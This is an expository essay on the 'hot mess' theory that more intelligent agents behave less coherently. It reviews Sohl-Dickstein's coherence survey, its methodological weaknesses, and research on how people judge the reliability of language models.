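# Whether highly intelligent agents are incoherent or only look so to human judges

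## The claim and the two explanations

The hot mess theory of intelligence is the claim that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, named the theory in a 2023 blog post. An agent here is anything that acts, such as an animal, a person, a company or an AI system. Coherence is how well an agent's beliefs, choices and actions fit together instead of undermining one another. In ordinary speech, a hot mess is someone in obvious disorder, and Sohl-Dickstein applied the phrase to humans in general. He observed that we seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet we pursue inconsistent goals, change them as we go and sabotage ourselves.

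Sohl-Dickstein wrote the post to challenge a common worry about AI, that a machine far more intelligent than people would pursue one goal single-mindedly and that the outcome could be catastrophic if its makers had got the goal even slightly wrong. The argument requires the machine to be extremely coherent as well as extremely intelligent, and he doubted that the two go together. He based his doubt partly on humans and partly on the large language models behind the chatbots of the time. In his experience, when these models misbehaved, they did something ill-conceived that changed with small details of the prompt or with the random seed, and they were almost never pursuing a rival goal.

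The post also reported a small survey in which people ranked the smarter entities as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein questioned his own conclusion when discussing the survey. Perhaps the raters just had more trouble understanding what the smarter creatures were doing. He suggested that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because we understand fewer of their actions. A sea anemone does very little that an observer could misread. But if a crow buries a nut, digs it up and buries it again a few yards away, a passer-by who hasn't noticed a second crow watching will think the first one is dithering.

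### Four senses of coherence

"Coherent" is a loose word, and the question that Sohl-Dickstein put to his raters already ran several ideas together. He asked how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour (a utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that an observer can describe the agent as choosing the highest). He also asked how well the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. In a footnote he restated the theory in yet another way, as a prediction that the failures of a very intelligent AI will be erratic and will not follow from some steady wrong goal. It helps to keep four senses apart:

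1. Describability by a single goal. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, and "keep the room at 20 degrees" covers everything it does.
2. Not undermining oneself. Someone who pays into a savings account every month, and then borrows at a higher rate of interest to cover the bills, fails on this count.
3. Consistency of beliefs and preferences. A man who believes that the bakery shuts at five, and also that he can buy a loaf there at six, holds beliefs that cannot both be true.
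4. Repeatability, which is acting alike when the same situation comes round again. A commuter who takes the same train every working day has it.

An agent can have one of these without another. Consider a doctor who is also raising two children, singing in a choir and growing vegetables. No single aim accounts for her week, but her aims are compatible, she has arranged her time so that none of them wrecks the others, and nothing she believes contradicts anything else she believes. She does badly on describability by a single goal and well on the rest. (Strictly, a utility function can put weight on many outcomes at once, so she may still be maximising one. What she lacks is a goal that an onlooker could state in a sentence.)

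Repeatable behaviour is also different from behaviour that serves an agent's goals. A man who joins a gym every January and stops going every February is predictable, but he defeats his own purpose each time. A footballer who varies which corner she aims her penalties at is less predictable, but this is sensible because a goalkeeper who could predict her shots would save more of them.

Readers discussed Sohl-Dickstein's post in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a thread on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum. One commenter pointed out that a simple reflex looks like the pursuit of a goal only in the narrow range of settings that it suits. A thermostat with a candle under its sensor, for example, will let the house freeze. Another commenter noted that simple behaviour is much easier to describe as maximising something. A ball rolling downhill is minimising its potential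 energy, but that doesn't make it better organised than a doctor. So a rater who takes "coherent" to mean "easy to sum up" will tend to mark capable agents down whether or not they undermine themselves.

Evidence about one sense therefore does not carry over to the others without further argument. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran the same AI models many times and measured something close to repeatability, but only in the models' errors. For consistency of beliefs, research on people provides a rough check, and the results go mildly against the hot mess theory. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* gives correlations of about .20 to .35 between intelligence and performance on tasks of probabilistic and scientific reasoning. Squaring these correlations shows that intelligence accounts for about 4 to 12 per cent of the variation between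 people, so many intelligent people still do badly. These tasks mostly test whether people reason soundly, which is not quite the same as whether their beliefs are consistent, and the range of human intelligence is narrow compared with the difference between a sea anemone and a crow. But anyone who takes the theory to be about conflicting beliefs still has to explain why the correlation is positive rather than negative.

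### The observer explanation and the capability explanation

An agent's capability is how well it can perform and over how wide a range of tasks. Suppose people do tend to judge more capable agents to be less coherent. There are two possible explanations for this tendency.

According to the observer explanation, judges see incoherence where there is none because they lack the information, the understanding or the definitions to see how a capable agent's behaviour fits together. The crow is an example. A commenter in the Alignment Forum thread argued more generally that greater intelligence often brings more goals and more ways of reaching them, so an observer who tries to predict the agent by matching means to ends will be wrong more often. The agent might be more goal-directed than a simpler one and still seem less so.

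Philosophers had debated a similar idea about humans decades earlier. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) sets out the positions. W. V. Quine observed that when a person seems to hold a blatantly inconsistent belief, we could have no better evidence that we are misdescribing what he believes. Daniel Dennett argued for a stronger thesis on similar grounds. He held that crediting anything with beliefs and desires means treating it as rational, so we have no firm basis for describing someone as believing contradictory things. If he is right, no experiment could show that people systematically reason irrationally. *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (Cohen, 2012; first published in 1981) is a classic defence of human reasoners against experiments that seem to show such irrationality.

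Stich thought that the experiments had already answered Dennett. In the selection task, which the psychologists P. C. Wason and P. N. Johnson-Laird studied, subjects see four half-masked cards and a rule: if there is a circle on the left of a card, there is a circle on the right. They must name the cards they need to unmask to find out whether the rule holds. The right answer is the card showing a circle on the left and the card showing no circle on the right. In one group of 128 university students, five answered correctly. When the experimenters removed the masks, many subjects agreed that the card with no circle on the right broke the rule, but still insisted that they had needed to see only the card with a circle on the left. Stich argued that the subjects understood the question and that there is nothing unstable about saying they held inconsistent beliefs.

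When the task was about sealed envelopes and postage stamps, 22 out of 24 people solved it. A defender of the subjects could argue that the wording of the abstract version may have led them to answer a different question, but this would have to be shown. The lasting lesson seems to be that the observer explanation is a factual claim about particular judges and agents, and cannot be made true by definition.

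Stich's own account of how we attribute beliefs still gives some support to the observer explanation. He proposed that when we describe an agent in terms of beliefs and desires, we presuppose that it resembles us in the relevant ways. Such descriptions fail only when the agent makes a mistake that we cannot imagine making ourselves. If this is correct, a judge's feeling that an agent makes no sense is the weakest evidence of incoherence when the agent is least like the judge, and an AI system that outperforms its judges may well be very unlike them.

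The capability explanation is that more capable agents really are less coherent, because doing more things in more domains makes consistency harder. Sohl-Dickstein argued that complex systems are harder to control than simple ones. Pursuing only one well-defined goal is a very strong constraint, and it should become harder to satisfy as a system grows more intelligent and therefore more complex.

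Another argument from the same thread is that a more capable agent has more actions to choose from, which makes choosing well harder. The gap between its best and typical performance therefore grows, and its errors look like disarray where a simpler agent's would look like inability. The commenter compared a person who runs the heater on a cold day with the window open to a thermostat that does the same. Both waste the same amount of heat, but we blame the person because she could have shut the window. This example seems to fall between the two explanations. The gap between what the person could do and what she did is real, but it looks like incoherence partly because we hold her to a higher standard.

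Both explanations can be partly true. One way to see this is to write the incoherence that a judge reports as a sum:

reported incoherence = actual incoherence + misreading

Either term on the right, or both, could grow with capability. The misreading term can also be negative, when a judge is charitable or misses a contradiction. A rating measures only the total, and more ratings of the same kind can't separate the two terms. As another commenter on the post put it, the survey had found only a relation between two sets of ratings.

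### What each explanation predicts

Separating the two terms requires changing something that should affect only one of them, or measuring conflict without relying on the judge. The table gives the predictions of each explanation taken alone.

| Question | Observer explanation | Capability explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the appearance fade when judges learn the agent's information, state or aims? | Yes, largely | Little; the conflict is still there |
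| Does it fade as judges become more expert? | Yes | No; experts may notice more conflict |
| Does conflict remain on tests that need no understanding of the agent? | No, or no more than for simpler agents | Yes, and more than for simpler agents |
| Can an opponent exploit it? | No; the behaviour only looks odd | Often, if the opponent can find the conflict |
| Does it grow with the range of tasks? | The appearance grows, measured conflict does not | Both grow |

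Telling judges more about the agent is the most direct of these checks. Judges often don't know about a hidden state, which is a fact about the agent or its situation that affects its choices but that the observer does not record. Hunger is the standard example. An animal that takes food in the morning and ignores it at noon can look inconsistent to an observer who does not know that it is no longer hungry. People do seem able to use such facts. *Incorporating If . . . Then . . . Signatures in Person Perception*, by Mendoza-Denton and Mischel, studied stable patterns in how a person's behaviour changes from one situation to another, and found that observers used such a pattern to infer the person's motives and traits. Inferring a motive falls a little short of judging the person coherent, though. Giving judges more facts also carries the risk that they will have enough to excuse any behaviour.

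Tests that don't require understanding the agent avoid that danger. In an experiment that Stich recounts, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people personality profiles and asked how likely it was that the person described belonged to various groups. For a profile that sounded unlike a lawyer but very like a Republican, people rated "Republican lawyer" as significantly more likely than "lawyer". Every Republican lawyer is a lawyer, so the two judgements conflict, and the experimenter can see this without knowing how the subjects think. Separate groups gave the two ratings, so strictly the conflict is between groups rather than within any one person's judgements. Such a test can reveal conflict in an agent much cleverer than the tester, but finding none on one test doesn't show whether the agent undermines itself elsewhere.

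Exploitation is a stricter standard, because it requires that the conflict leave the agent worse off. The textbook case is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee it a loss. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to a drink he prefers. If he starts with tea, he can trade it for juice, then coffee, then tea again, and end up with the same drink and three pence less.

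The absence of losses is weaker evidence of an agent's coherence than it seems. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability rises tenfold while that fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.4, effective capability still rises fivefold. An agent could therefore become less coherent yet win more often, and its opponents might never be strong enough to exploit its incoherence.

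The range of tasks is the hardest row to use for telling the two explanations apart, because on both of them agents look more incoherent as the range widens. It also matters whether one counts environments or behaviours. One commenter proposed that intelligent things operate in a wider variety of environments, and that judges mistake the resulting variety of behaviour for incoherence. In a reply in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, another objected that amoebae live everywhere people do and in many places people do not, while thermostats work in deep-sea vents and in probes beyond Pluto. On this view, humans stand out for how many different things they do. If so, a study that widened the range of settings an agent works in, but not the range of things it does, would test the wrong variable.

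## A survey in which smarter entities were ranked less coherent

Sohl-Dickstein accepted that there is no agreed way to measure intelligence or coherence across animals, people, organisations and machines, but he asked people for their judgements anyway. He reasoned that the worry about single-minded machines relies on the same loosely defined terms, so it was fair to test it using whatever people take those terms to mean.

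### How the survey worked

He recruited 14 people he knew. All had a PhD or were working towards one, and most had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them made lists: one of well-known machine learning models of varying capability, one of non-human organisms, one of well-known people of varying intelligence, and one of institutions such as companies, governments and non-profits. The lists contained 60 entities in total.

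Five people then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. He told the intelligence raters to judge an entity's capability and to ignore, as far as possible, how effectively it uses that capability. He gave the coherence raters the question described earlier, which he phrased in three ways, in terms of a single utility function, self-consistent goals and the absence of self-undermining. He also told them to judge a machine learning model by how it behaves on tasks after training, not by the training itself.

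One person both compiled the list of organisms and sorted by intelligence, so 14 people filled 15 roles. Hägele and colleagues restate the survey in an appendix and give the number of subjects as 15. They describe the same eleven raters, and the discrepancy does not affect the result.

To avoid steering the answers, Sohl-Dickstein kept his hypothesis from the subjects, let them choose the entities, and shuffled the starting order for each rater. Nobody ranked entities by both intelligence and coherence, so no rater could adjust one ranking to fit a theory about the other. These steps guard against the experimenter's bias better than against assumptions the raters share. The coherence raters still knew that a person is smarter than a beetle, and the wording they saw included "hot mess", a phrase usually used for people.

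He averaged the positions that the raters gave each entity. For example, if the five intelligence raters put a crow 10th, 12th, 9th, 15th and 14th, its score would be 12. He did the same for coherence and plotted one average against the other. He also calculated the standard error of each average, which indicates how much it might shift with a different group of similar raters.

The entities that one set of raters considered smarter were generally the ones that the other set considered less coherent. This was true in all three groups that he plotted separately: living creatures (people included), organisations and machine learning models. It was also true within each group when he plotted them together, but machine learning models were rated far less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence.

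This last comparison is the shakiest part of the result. At least one rater told Sohl-Dickstein that they had ranked every organisation as more intelligent than every individual human, because organisations consist of humans and the rater had no better way to compare the two. By one reader's count of the published data, only two of the five intelligence raters put GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, above an oak tree. The same reader thought that the machines' average positions were all below those of everything else, including the oak and the ant. If so, there were hardly any living creatures at the machines' level to compare them with. The separate plots are safer, because Sohl-Dickstein used only the order of entities within each group for those.

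The gap between machines and living things, if it is real, counts slightly against the observer explanation. Under that explanation, behaviour should look more orderly to people who know it better. The raters included people who work with machine learning models professionally, and few of them are likely to have spent as long studying beetles. Sohl-Dickstein suggested instead that the gap arises because evolution lets extra intelligence persist only when animals use it, though he added that evolution does not necessarily favour coherence.

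The survey provides little evidence about differences between people. The subject who listed the humans was uncomfortable naming anyone regarded as unusually stupid, so the list ran from roughly median intelligence upwards. The reader who examined the data thought the human points alone gave the theory little support. Such a narrow range would make any relation look weaker, so this isn't much evidence against the theory either. But the weak result among humans does suggest that the slope for living creatures comes mainly from differences between species.

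### Agreement on intelligence, disagreement on coherence

Sohl-Dickstein also checked how far the raters agreed by calculating a rank correlation for every pair who had sorted by the same attribute. The correlation is 1 when two people produce the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Raters who sorted by intelligence produced similar orders, even for entities of different kinds, while those who sorted by coherence often disagreed widely.

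How much the raters' disagreement weakens the result depends on why they disagreed. If all six had the same idea of coherence and were just unsure where to rank the entities, their disagreement would be noise. Noise tends to flatten a slope, not create one, so the true relation might be even stronger than it looks. Averaging over raters removes some of the noise, and Sohl-Dickstein reported that the standard errors were smaller than the effect.

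The other possibility is that the raters understood "coherent" in different ways. For example, six raters might rank an ant, a crow and a human, giving 3 points to the most coherent and 1 to the least. Three of them take "coherent" to mean "easy to sum up", and all give the ant 3, the crow 2 and the human 1. The other three take it to mean "does not undermine itself" and see no pattern, so their scores average 2 for each animal. Across all six raters, the ant scores 2.5, the crow 2 and the human 1.5. The average falls steadily as intelligence rises, although scores based on the second meaning are unrelated to intelligence.

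A small standard error would not show that the raters were all rating the same thing, because it measures only how precisely their average is known. Sohl-Dickstein himself said that the raters' disagreement should make us suspicious of what the coherence question measures. He called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive. He published the anonymised rankings, so anyone can check whether the six coherence raters fall into distinct groups, though a split among so few people would be only weak evidence.

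The rankings of fictional characters suggest how differently people can understand such a task. The list of humans included a few of these characters, and he decided before the sorting began to analyse them separately. Some raters placed them among the real people, some grouped them with organisations, and some gave them the lowest possible intelligence. He could not interpret these rankings, so he left the characters out of the results.

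### What the coherence raters may have been ranking

The post drew a long discussion in 2023. A second discussion followed in 2026 under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong about the work of Hägele and colleagues. Readers in both discussions suggested what the raters might have had in mind.

One commenter in the later discussion argued that the question merges at least two ideas. The first, suggested by talk of a fixed utility function or a self-consistent set of goals, is whether an agent wants something fairly specific. The second, self-undermining, is whether the agent's parts work against one another. An agent with very complicated values can do badly on the first and well on the second, as the doctor with the choir and the vegetables did. The commenter thought the first idea largely explains why a thermostat seems more coherent than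 Google. If so, the finding is hardly surprising, since it amounts to observing that more intelligent agents can pursue more complicated goals, which need not have much to do with each other.

Another participant in the same discussion defended the raters. This commenter probably agreed with most of their judgements, and took them to be about how well an agent's parts work together, compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. One example was Google, which is more capable but less coherent in this sense than when it had fewer than ten employees. The other was someone who learns the theorems in a textbook superficially. This person becomes more capable, because they can now solve the problems in the book, but their knowledge becomes less integrated, because they don't see how the theorems connect with the rest of their mathematics and might not recognise when to use them.

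These cases fit the capability explanation, and if the raters had similar cases in mind, the survey detected something real. But a rater who ranks Google as less coherent than a small start-up could be thinking of either idea, because the start-up is easier to describe and its parts probably get in each other's way less.

The suspicion that raters reward whatever is easy to describe is strongest for plants and simple devices. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the earlier discussion, a commenter asked readers to picture an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. When the tree is thirsty, it will not pull the lever. A rat might well learn to, and so do a better job of pursuing the obvious goal. The oak still feels more coherent than the rat, because a simpler model is enough to describe it. (Another commenter looked into whether plants can learn this sort of thing, and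 found that the few positive results seem not to have replicated.)

People also easily overlook incoherence in simple creatures. Another comment in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* mentioned that a misplaced scent trail can lead an ant to walk in circles, a very clear case of self-defeating behaviour, although the commenter did not know how often this happens. A rater who has never heard of it will assume the ant is coherent. The misreading term in the earlier sum would then be negative for ants and perhaps positive for people, so a slope could appear even if both were equally incoherent.

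Describability does not seem to fully explain the rankings, though. One commenter complained that a notion of coherence has little value here if it makes an ant more coherent than AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. AlphaGo's behaviour is easy to sum up, since all it does is try to win at Go. If raters did put it below the ant, they must have had something other than describability in mind, or perhaps they had no settled way to apply the question to a program.

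Raters may also have mistaken variety for disorder. An entity's behaviour can be more varied because it lives in more environments or because it does more things. The commenter who replied about amoebas and thermostats gave the second explanation, and also compared ants with sloths. Ants have colonised most of the world, and a single ant may work in the nursery, forage outside and fight, while a sloth moves from branch to branch in a few habitats. The commenter argued that people put up with the complexity of their own behaviour because it gives them power over their surroundings.

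The reply seems right about where organisms live, but the original proposal was about where raters expect to find them, and raters probably picture an amoeba in a drop of pond water. To control for variety of behaviour, a researcher could give raters the same number of described actions for each entity, say ten, and see how much of the slope remains.

One commenter in the 2023 discussion also suggested that agents with many goals are harder to predict and that a larger set of options makes errors look like disarray. The commenter thought both ideas apply best to very different agents, such as two species, and was less sure that they apply to comparisons between people or between organisations. The slope for organisations may therefore need a separate explanation.

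### Who got onto the lists

A commenter in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* offered a possible explanation for why smarter organisations were ranked less coherent. The organisations in the survey were probably ones that people have heard of, and both intelligence and coherence help an organisation become known. Selecting well-known organisations can by itself produce a negative relation between the two traits, even if they are unrelated among organisations in general, an effect called collider bias.

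Suppose, for example, that organisations score 1, 2 or 3 on intelligence and 1, 2 or 3 on coherence, and that all nine combinations are equally common. Mean coherence is then 2 at every level of intelligence. Now suppose that an organisation becomes well known only if its two scores add up to at least 4.

| Intelligence | Coherence scores among well-known organisations | Mean coherence |
|---|---|---|
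| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |

The least intelligent organisations become known only if they are perfectly coherent, while the most intelligent become known however incoherent they are. The correlation between intelligence and coherence is therefore −0.5 across the six types that become known, although it is zero across all nine. This negative correlation depends on both qualities contributing to fame. If an organisation needed only an intelligence of at least 2 to become known, mean coherence would be 2 at both remaining intelligence levels and the correlation would be zero.

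Selection of this kind differs from both the observer explanation and the capability explanation. The raters in the example could be right about every organisation they rank, and the brilliant ones they know would really be less coherent on average. But they would still be wrong to infer that an organisation becomes less coherent as it becomes more intelligent, which is the inference that matters for predictions about future AI.

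The objection applies more clearly to some of the lists than to others. Sohl-Dickstein asked for well-known models and well-known humans. He asked only for diverse institutions, but anyone who writes such a list from memory will name institutions they have heard of. Either intelligence or coherence could make a machine learning model famous, since researchers adopt models that work dependably and also talk about erratic ones that do something new. The request for non-human organisms didn't mention fame, and people don't list an ant or an oak because it is clever or well organised. The commenter therefore limited the objection to organisations, and thought that the rankings of animals and plants reflect how easy they are to describe. Survival may partly have the same effect on species as fame, since a species that was both stupid and self-defeating would have died out, but this is speculation,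 and survival depends on many other things.

The instruction to ignore effectiveness could produce a similar pattern. Suppose, following the rule of thumb described earlier, that what an entity achieves is its capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If two institutions each achieve 12 units, and people credit one with a capability of 24 and the other with 15, then the first must be applying half of its capability and the second four fifths. Among entities that achieve about the same amount, the ones that seem smarter will therefore always seem less coherent. This might matter for large institutions with similar records, but it can't account for the difference between ants and humans, whose achievements differ enormously.

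### The proposed improvements

Sohl-Dickstein ended his post with suggestions for improving the survey, and several of them would address these objections. One was to replace sorting with paired comparisons, such as whether an ostrich or an ant is smarter. An entity's position in a sorted list depends on what else is on the list. With enough paired answers, a researcher could instead give each entity an Elo score, like those used in chess. The gap between two entities' scores would predict what fraction of people would call one smarter, or more coherent, than the other. Raters could also stick to comparisons they know something about, which would help with a complaint from the 2023 discussion that nobody in the survey could judge which of two image-recognition models is more coherent.

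He also proposed varying the definition of coherence to see how the relation changes. This is probably his most useful suggestion for deciding between the two explanations. One group could rank entities by how well a single goal describes them, and another by how much they undermine themselves. If the slope appeared only in the first group's rankings, the survey would have measured little more than ease of description. If it appeared in both, the capability explanation would gain some support, although the raters could still be misreading what they see.

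He also suggested using a wider range of raters and choosing the entities more systematically. For example, drawing companies at random from an official register would remove most of the bias toward famous companies.

More ambitiously, he wanted to replace the ratings with measurements. For intelligence, he suggested using parameter count or training computation for AI models, brain size relative to body size for animals, and IQ for people. For coherence in living things and organisations, he proposed identifying a limiting resource, such as food, time, money or staff, and estimating what share of it goes to activities not directly linked to survival and reproduction, or to the organisation's mission. A higher share would indicate lower coherence.

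Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that the measure depends heavily on what counts as off-mission. Suppose a charity has 40 staff, of whom 10 do work unrelated to its cause and another 8 raise funds. Its incoherence is 0.25 if fundraising serves the mission and 0.45 if it does not. Play in young animals and displays that attract mates raise the same problem. The result also depends on what the observer understands. Someone who doesn't know what a crow gains from playing will record the time as wasted, and clever animals may well do more things whose purpose is hard to see. Sohl-Dickstein hoped that the effect would be large enough to survive such choices, and said that researchers should test whether it does.

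He also proposed measuring how well an AI model's performance holds up under small changes, for instance to the wording of the task or the random seed. Hägele and colleagues, a team that includes him, partly did this by running the same models repeatedly with different seeds and, on multiple-choice tests, with different worked examples in the prompt. They described this as taking the hypothesis from survey data to empirical measurement. They found no consistent relation between a model's size and the share of its error that varies from run to run.

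Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper reused the 2023 survey rather than repeating it. It reversed the coherence rankings, relabelled them "error-incoherence" and plotted them beside the new experiments. The label is misleading, because elsewhere in the paper it means the share of a model's error that is due to variance, which Sohl-Dickstein had not asked his raters about. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* called it "unserious" to present the survey as a separate line of evidence. One of the "Hot Mess" researchers replied that two of the three settings in a summary figure showed a robust positive relation between intelligence and incoherence, but one of those two was the survey. Without it, the figure shows a mixed result for language models and a positive one for small models that the team trained on an artificial task.

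Another survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), asked respondents which of a range of biological and artificial entities they would consider intelligent. It also notes the objection that intelligence may not come in degrees, because different kinds of cognition may not form a hierarchy. If this is right, ranking 60 entities by intelligence is questionable too, however well the raters agree.

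As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a version of the coherence survey with paired comparisons or varied definitions, or an estimate of the share of resources that animals or organisations spend on things other than their goals. A small study of either kind could easily have escaped notice. Sohl-Dickstein published his analysis code and the rankings, so repeating the survey with only the coherence question reworded would require little more than new volunteers.

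## How well people and benchmarks judge capable AI systems

Nobody can check whether the survey's raters misjudged the crow or the oak tree, because there is no independent measure of their coherence. Judgements about AI models are easier to check in one respect. Researchers can ask people to predict which questions a model will answer correctly, then test the model on those questions. If people's predictions keep turning out wrong, the model will tend to seem inconsistent to them, whether or not it undermines or contradicts itself.

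### Inferring one answer from another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use a model's answer to one question to predict which others it will get right. They showed each participant a question and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. The participant then saw how a model had responded to a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions for comparing models).

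For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore steered later rounds of the survey towards pairs that were likely to change estimates, and trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict when a change would happen. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that had not, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time. A rule based only on whether the AI system's answer was right scored 60%, and guessing would score 50%. So people seem to generalise in fairly regular ways. Wrong answers also appear to change estimates more often than right ones. BERT's predicted chance of a change averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

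The researchers then used BERT's predictions in place of human judgements and scored eight language models on how well those predicted beliefs matched what each model could do. The ranking depended on how cautious the user was. For a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely than not to be right, GPT-4 came first with 0.569 out of 1, and Alpaca 7B, a much smaller model, came last with 0.466. For a user who demands 99% confidence, a wrong answer counts 99 times as heavily as a right one, and GPT-4 came last with 0.379 while Alpaca came first with 0.392.

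Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can induce false confidence, but the effect is small. Because the score weights wrong answers so heavily, it is close to one minus the confidence that people would have had in those answers. That confidence is about 61% for Alpaca and only a percentage point or two higher for GPT-4. Scores also fall as size increases across Meta's three Llama-2 models (0.388, 0.386 and 0.381), which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the scores come from only 500 sampled pairs of questions.

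This result is also better evidence about the judges than about the models. Participants did not know which model they were judging, and BERT received only the two questions and whether the model had got the earlier one right. A stronger model gets more of those earlier questions right, so judges are more likely to predict that it will answer other questions correctly, including ones it will fail. GPT-4 could therefore have come last even if its errors were no more scattered than Alpaca's.

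A hypothetical case from the same work shows how a more capable model could actually do worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who has seen the second model solve multivariable problems will probably trust it with single-variable ones too, and so will get more wrong answers than a user who gives the first model only arithmetic.

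Some real failures are harder to blame on the judges. Llama-2 70B correctly solved a problem about football players swapping positions, then got an almost identically worded problem wrong. People who saw the correct answer raised their estimate of the model's chance of solving the other problem, as most people would.

### Errors on easy questions

A model's failures on hard questions would matter less if people could count on it to get easy ones right. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for a range of questions easy enough for models to answer reliably. They tested 32 models from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and the open BLOOM project. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule. The researchers phrased each question in 15 ways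 and collected about 4.2 million answers.

They also ran two studies with people, most of them non-experts. In one, participants judged how hard the questions were, and the researchers used these judgements to give each question a score from 0 to 100, which is the percentage of average people expected to fail it. In the other, participants judged whether the models' answers were correct.

The harder people expected a question to be, the less often the models got it right, and the correlations were high everywhere except for BLOOM on addition. But the models still made errors on even the easiest questions in almost every case. The one clear exception was GPT-4 on science, which was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest questions, after correcting for guessing on the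 science test.

The participants who checked answers often accepted wrong ones. They were dependable only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple. Newer models made checking more important because they seldom declined to answer. They usually gave a plausible wrong answer where an early model would ramble or give a non-answer.

A weak model can therefore be easier to predict than a strong one, because it fails at almost everything. Zhou and colleagues give the example of early models that couldn't add 20 and 183. Nobody used them for addition, so their failures didn't let anyone down. Later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, so users were surprised when one failed at "Add 3913 and 92". The sea anemone similarly seems coherent partly because it does so little.

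The more capable models, which developers had trained to follow instructions, were more consistent than raw models when the wording changed. They were more likely to stay right, or stay wrong, although their errors matched human expectations of difficulty less well. Anyone who cites this work for the hot mess theory needs to explain why that mismatch should count for more than the consistency.

Both sets of results about AI are out of date. The 32 models came out between 2020 and 2023, and Zhou and colleagues excluded models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, which they thought might behave differently. Leading systems in 2026 use both, so the percentages cannot be applied to them, though the methods could be.

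### Jaggedness and the order of difficulty

Jaggedness is strong performance on some tasks and weak performance on others that people expect to be no harder. A defender of the models can reply that people judge difficulty by what is hard for humans, and that models may look uneven only for this reason. Humans would look jagged too if tasks were ranked by how hard they are for a pocket calculator, since most of us can recognise a friend from behind but can't multiply two six-digit numbers in our heads.

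Suppose people rank six tasks from easiest to hardest, and a model succeeds at tasks 1, 2, 4 and 6 but fails at 3 and 5. The model looks erratic in this order. If we reorder the tasks as 1, 2, 4, 6, 3, 5, it succeeds at the first four and fails at the last two. Zhou and colleagues would give the reordered results a perfect score for difficulty concordance, their measure of how closely a model follows a pattern of succeeding up to some level of difficulty and failing beyond it.

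Any set of passes and fails, even one decided by coin tosses, can be made to look coherent by reordering the tasks after seeing the results. A new ordering explains something only if we can fix it in advance and it then predicts results on fresh tasks. Sometimes this seems possible. For example, language models read text in chunks that are usually longer than a letter, so there is reason to expect them to struggle with short anagrams that people find easy. But the high correlations with human difficulty suggest that the human ordering already fits these models fairly well, and that much of what needs explaining is scattered failures on tasks that people find easy.

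Some unevenness would also survive every reordering:

- If one model can solve anagrams but not rearrange schedules, and another can do the reverse, then no single order fits both. There would have to be a separate scale of difficulty for each model.
- If a model gets a sum right when the prompt is "3913 + 92 =" and wrong when the prompt is "Add 3913 and 92", there is nowhere to put the sum. Someone could list the two phrasings as separate tasks, but the order would then depend on a detail that makes no difference to the problem.
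- If the answer changes when the same model receives the same words again, even that way out is closed.

The two football problems are a borderline case. An ordering could place one below the model's limit and the other above it, but without an independent reason to separate them, it would only record what happened. So the argument about human ordering seems much better at explaining gaps between kinds of task than gaps within one kind. The capability explanation could still account for gaps within a kind, although none of this shows that those gaps grow as models improve.

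### Unpredictability and the attribution of mind

Unpredictable behaviour could also affect the survey result if people take it as a sign of a mind. They might then rate an erratic entity as both more intelligent and less coherent, so intelligence and incoherence would be correlated in the ratings even if they were actually unrelated.

Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested the first step in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*. The more often a student's computer malfunctioned, the more the student felt that it had a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52 among 49 students) or behaved as if it had beliefs and desires (0.34 among another 63). Computers that malfunction often might also differ in other ways, such as being older, so the researchers followed this with an experiment.

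In one experiment, 32 people read descriptions of about 30 robotic gadgets, each of which had a predictable and an unpredictable version. For a furry alarm clock called Clocky, the predictable version said the owner could program it either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed snooze. The unpredictable version said it would do one or the other, and didn't mention any control. Each participant saw half the gadgets described as predictable and half as unpredictable, and the two groups saw opposite halves, so differences between the gadgets could not explain the result. Participants rated the gadgets' intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions on a scale from 1 to 7. They attributed more mind to the unpredictable gadgets (2.02) than to the predictable ones (1.69).

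This is not enough to explain the survey results. Both averages are near the bottom of the scale, and having a mind is different from being intelligent. Participants also rated the unpredictable gadgets as less efficient (3.34 versus 4.11), a larger gap in the opposite direction. However, perceived inefficiency might not have lowered the survey's intelligence ratings, because Sohl-Dickstein had told his intelligence raters to disregard how effectively an entity uses its capability. Using separate groups of raters would not protect the results if both groups were thinking of the same erratic behaviour. Asking people how intelligent the gadgets are could settle much of this.

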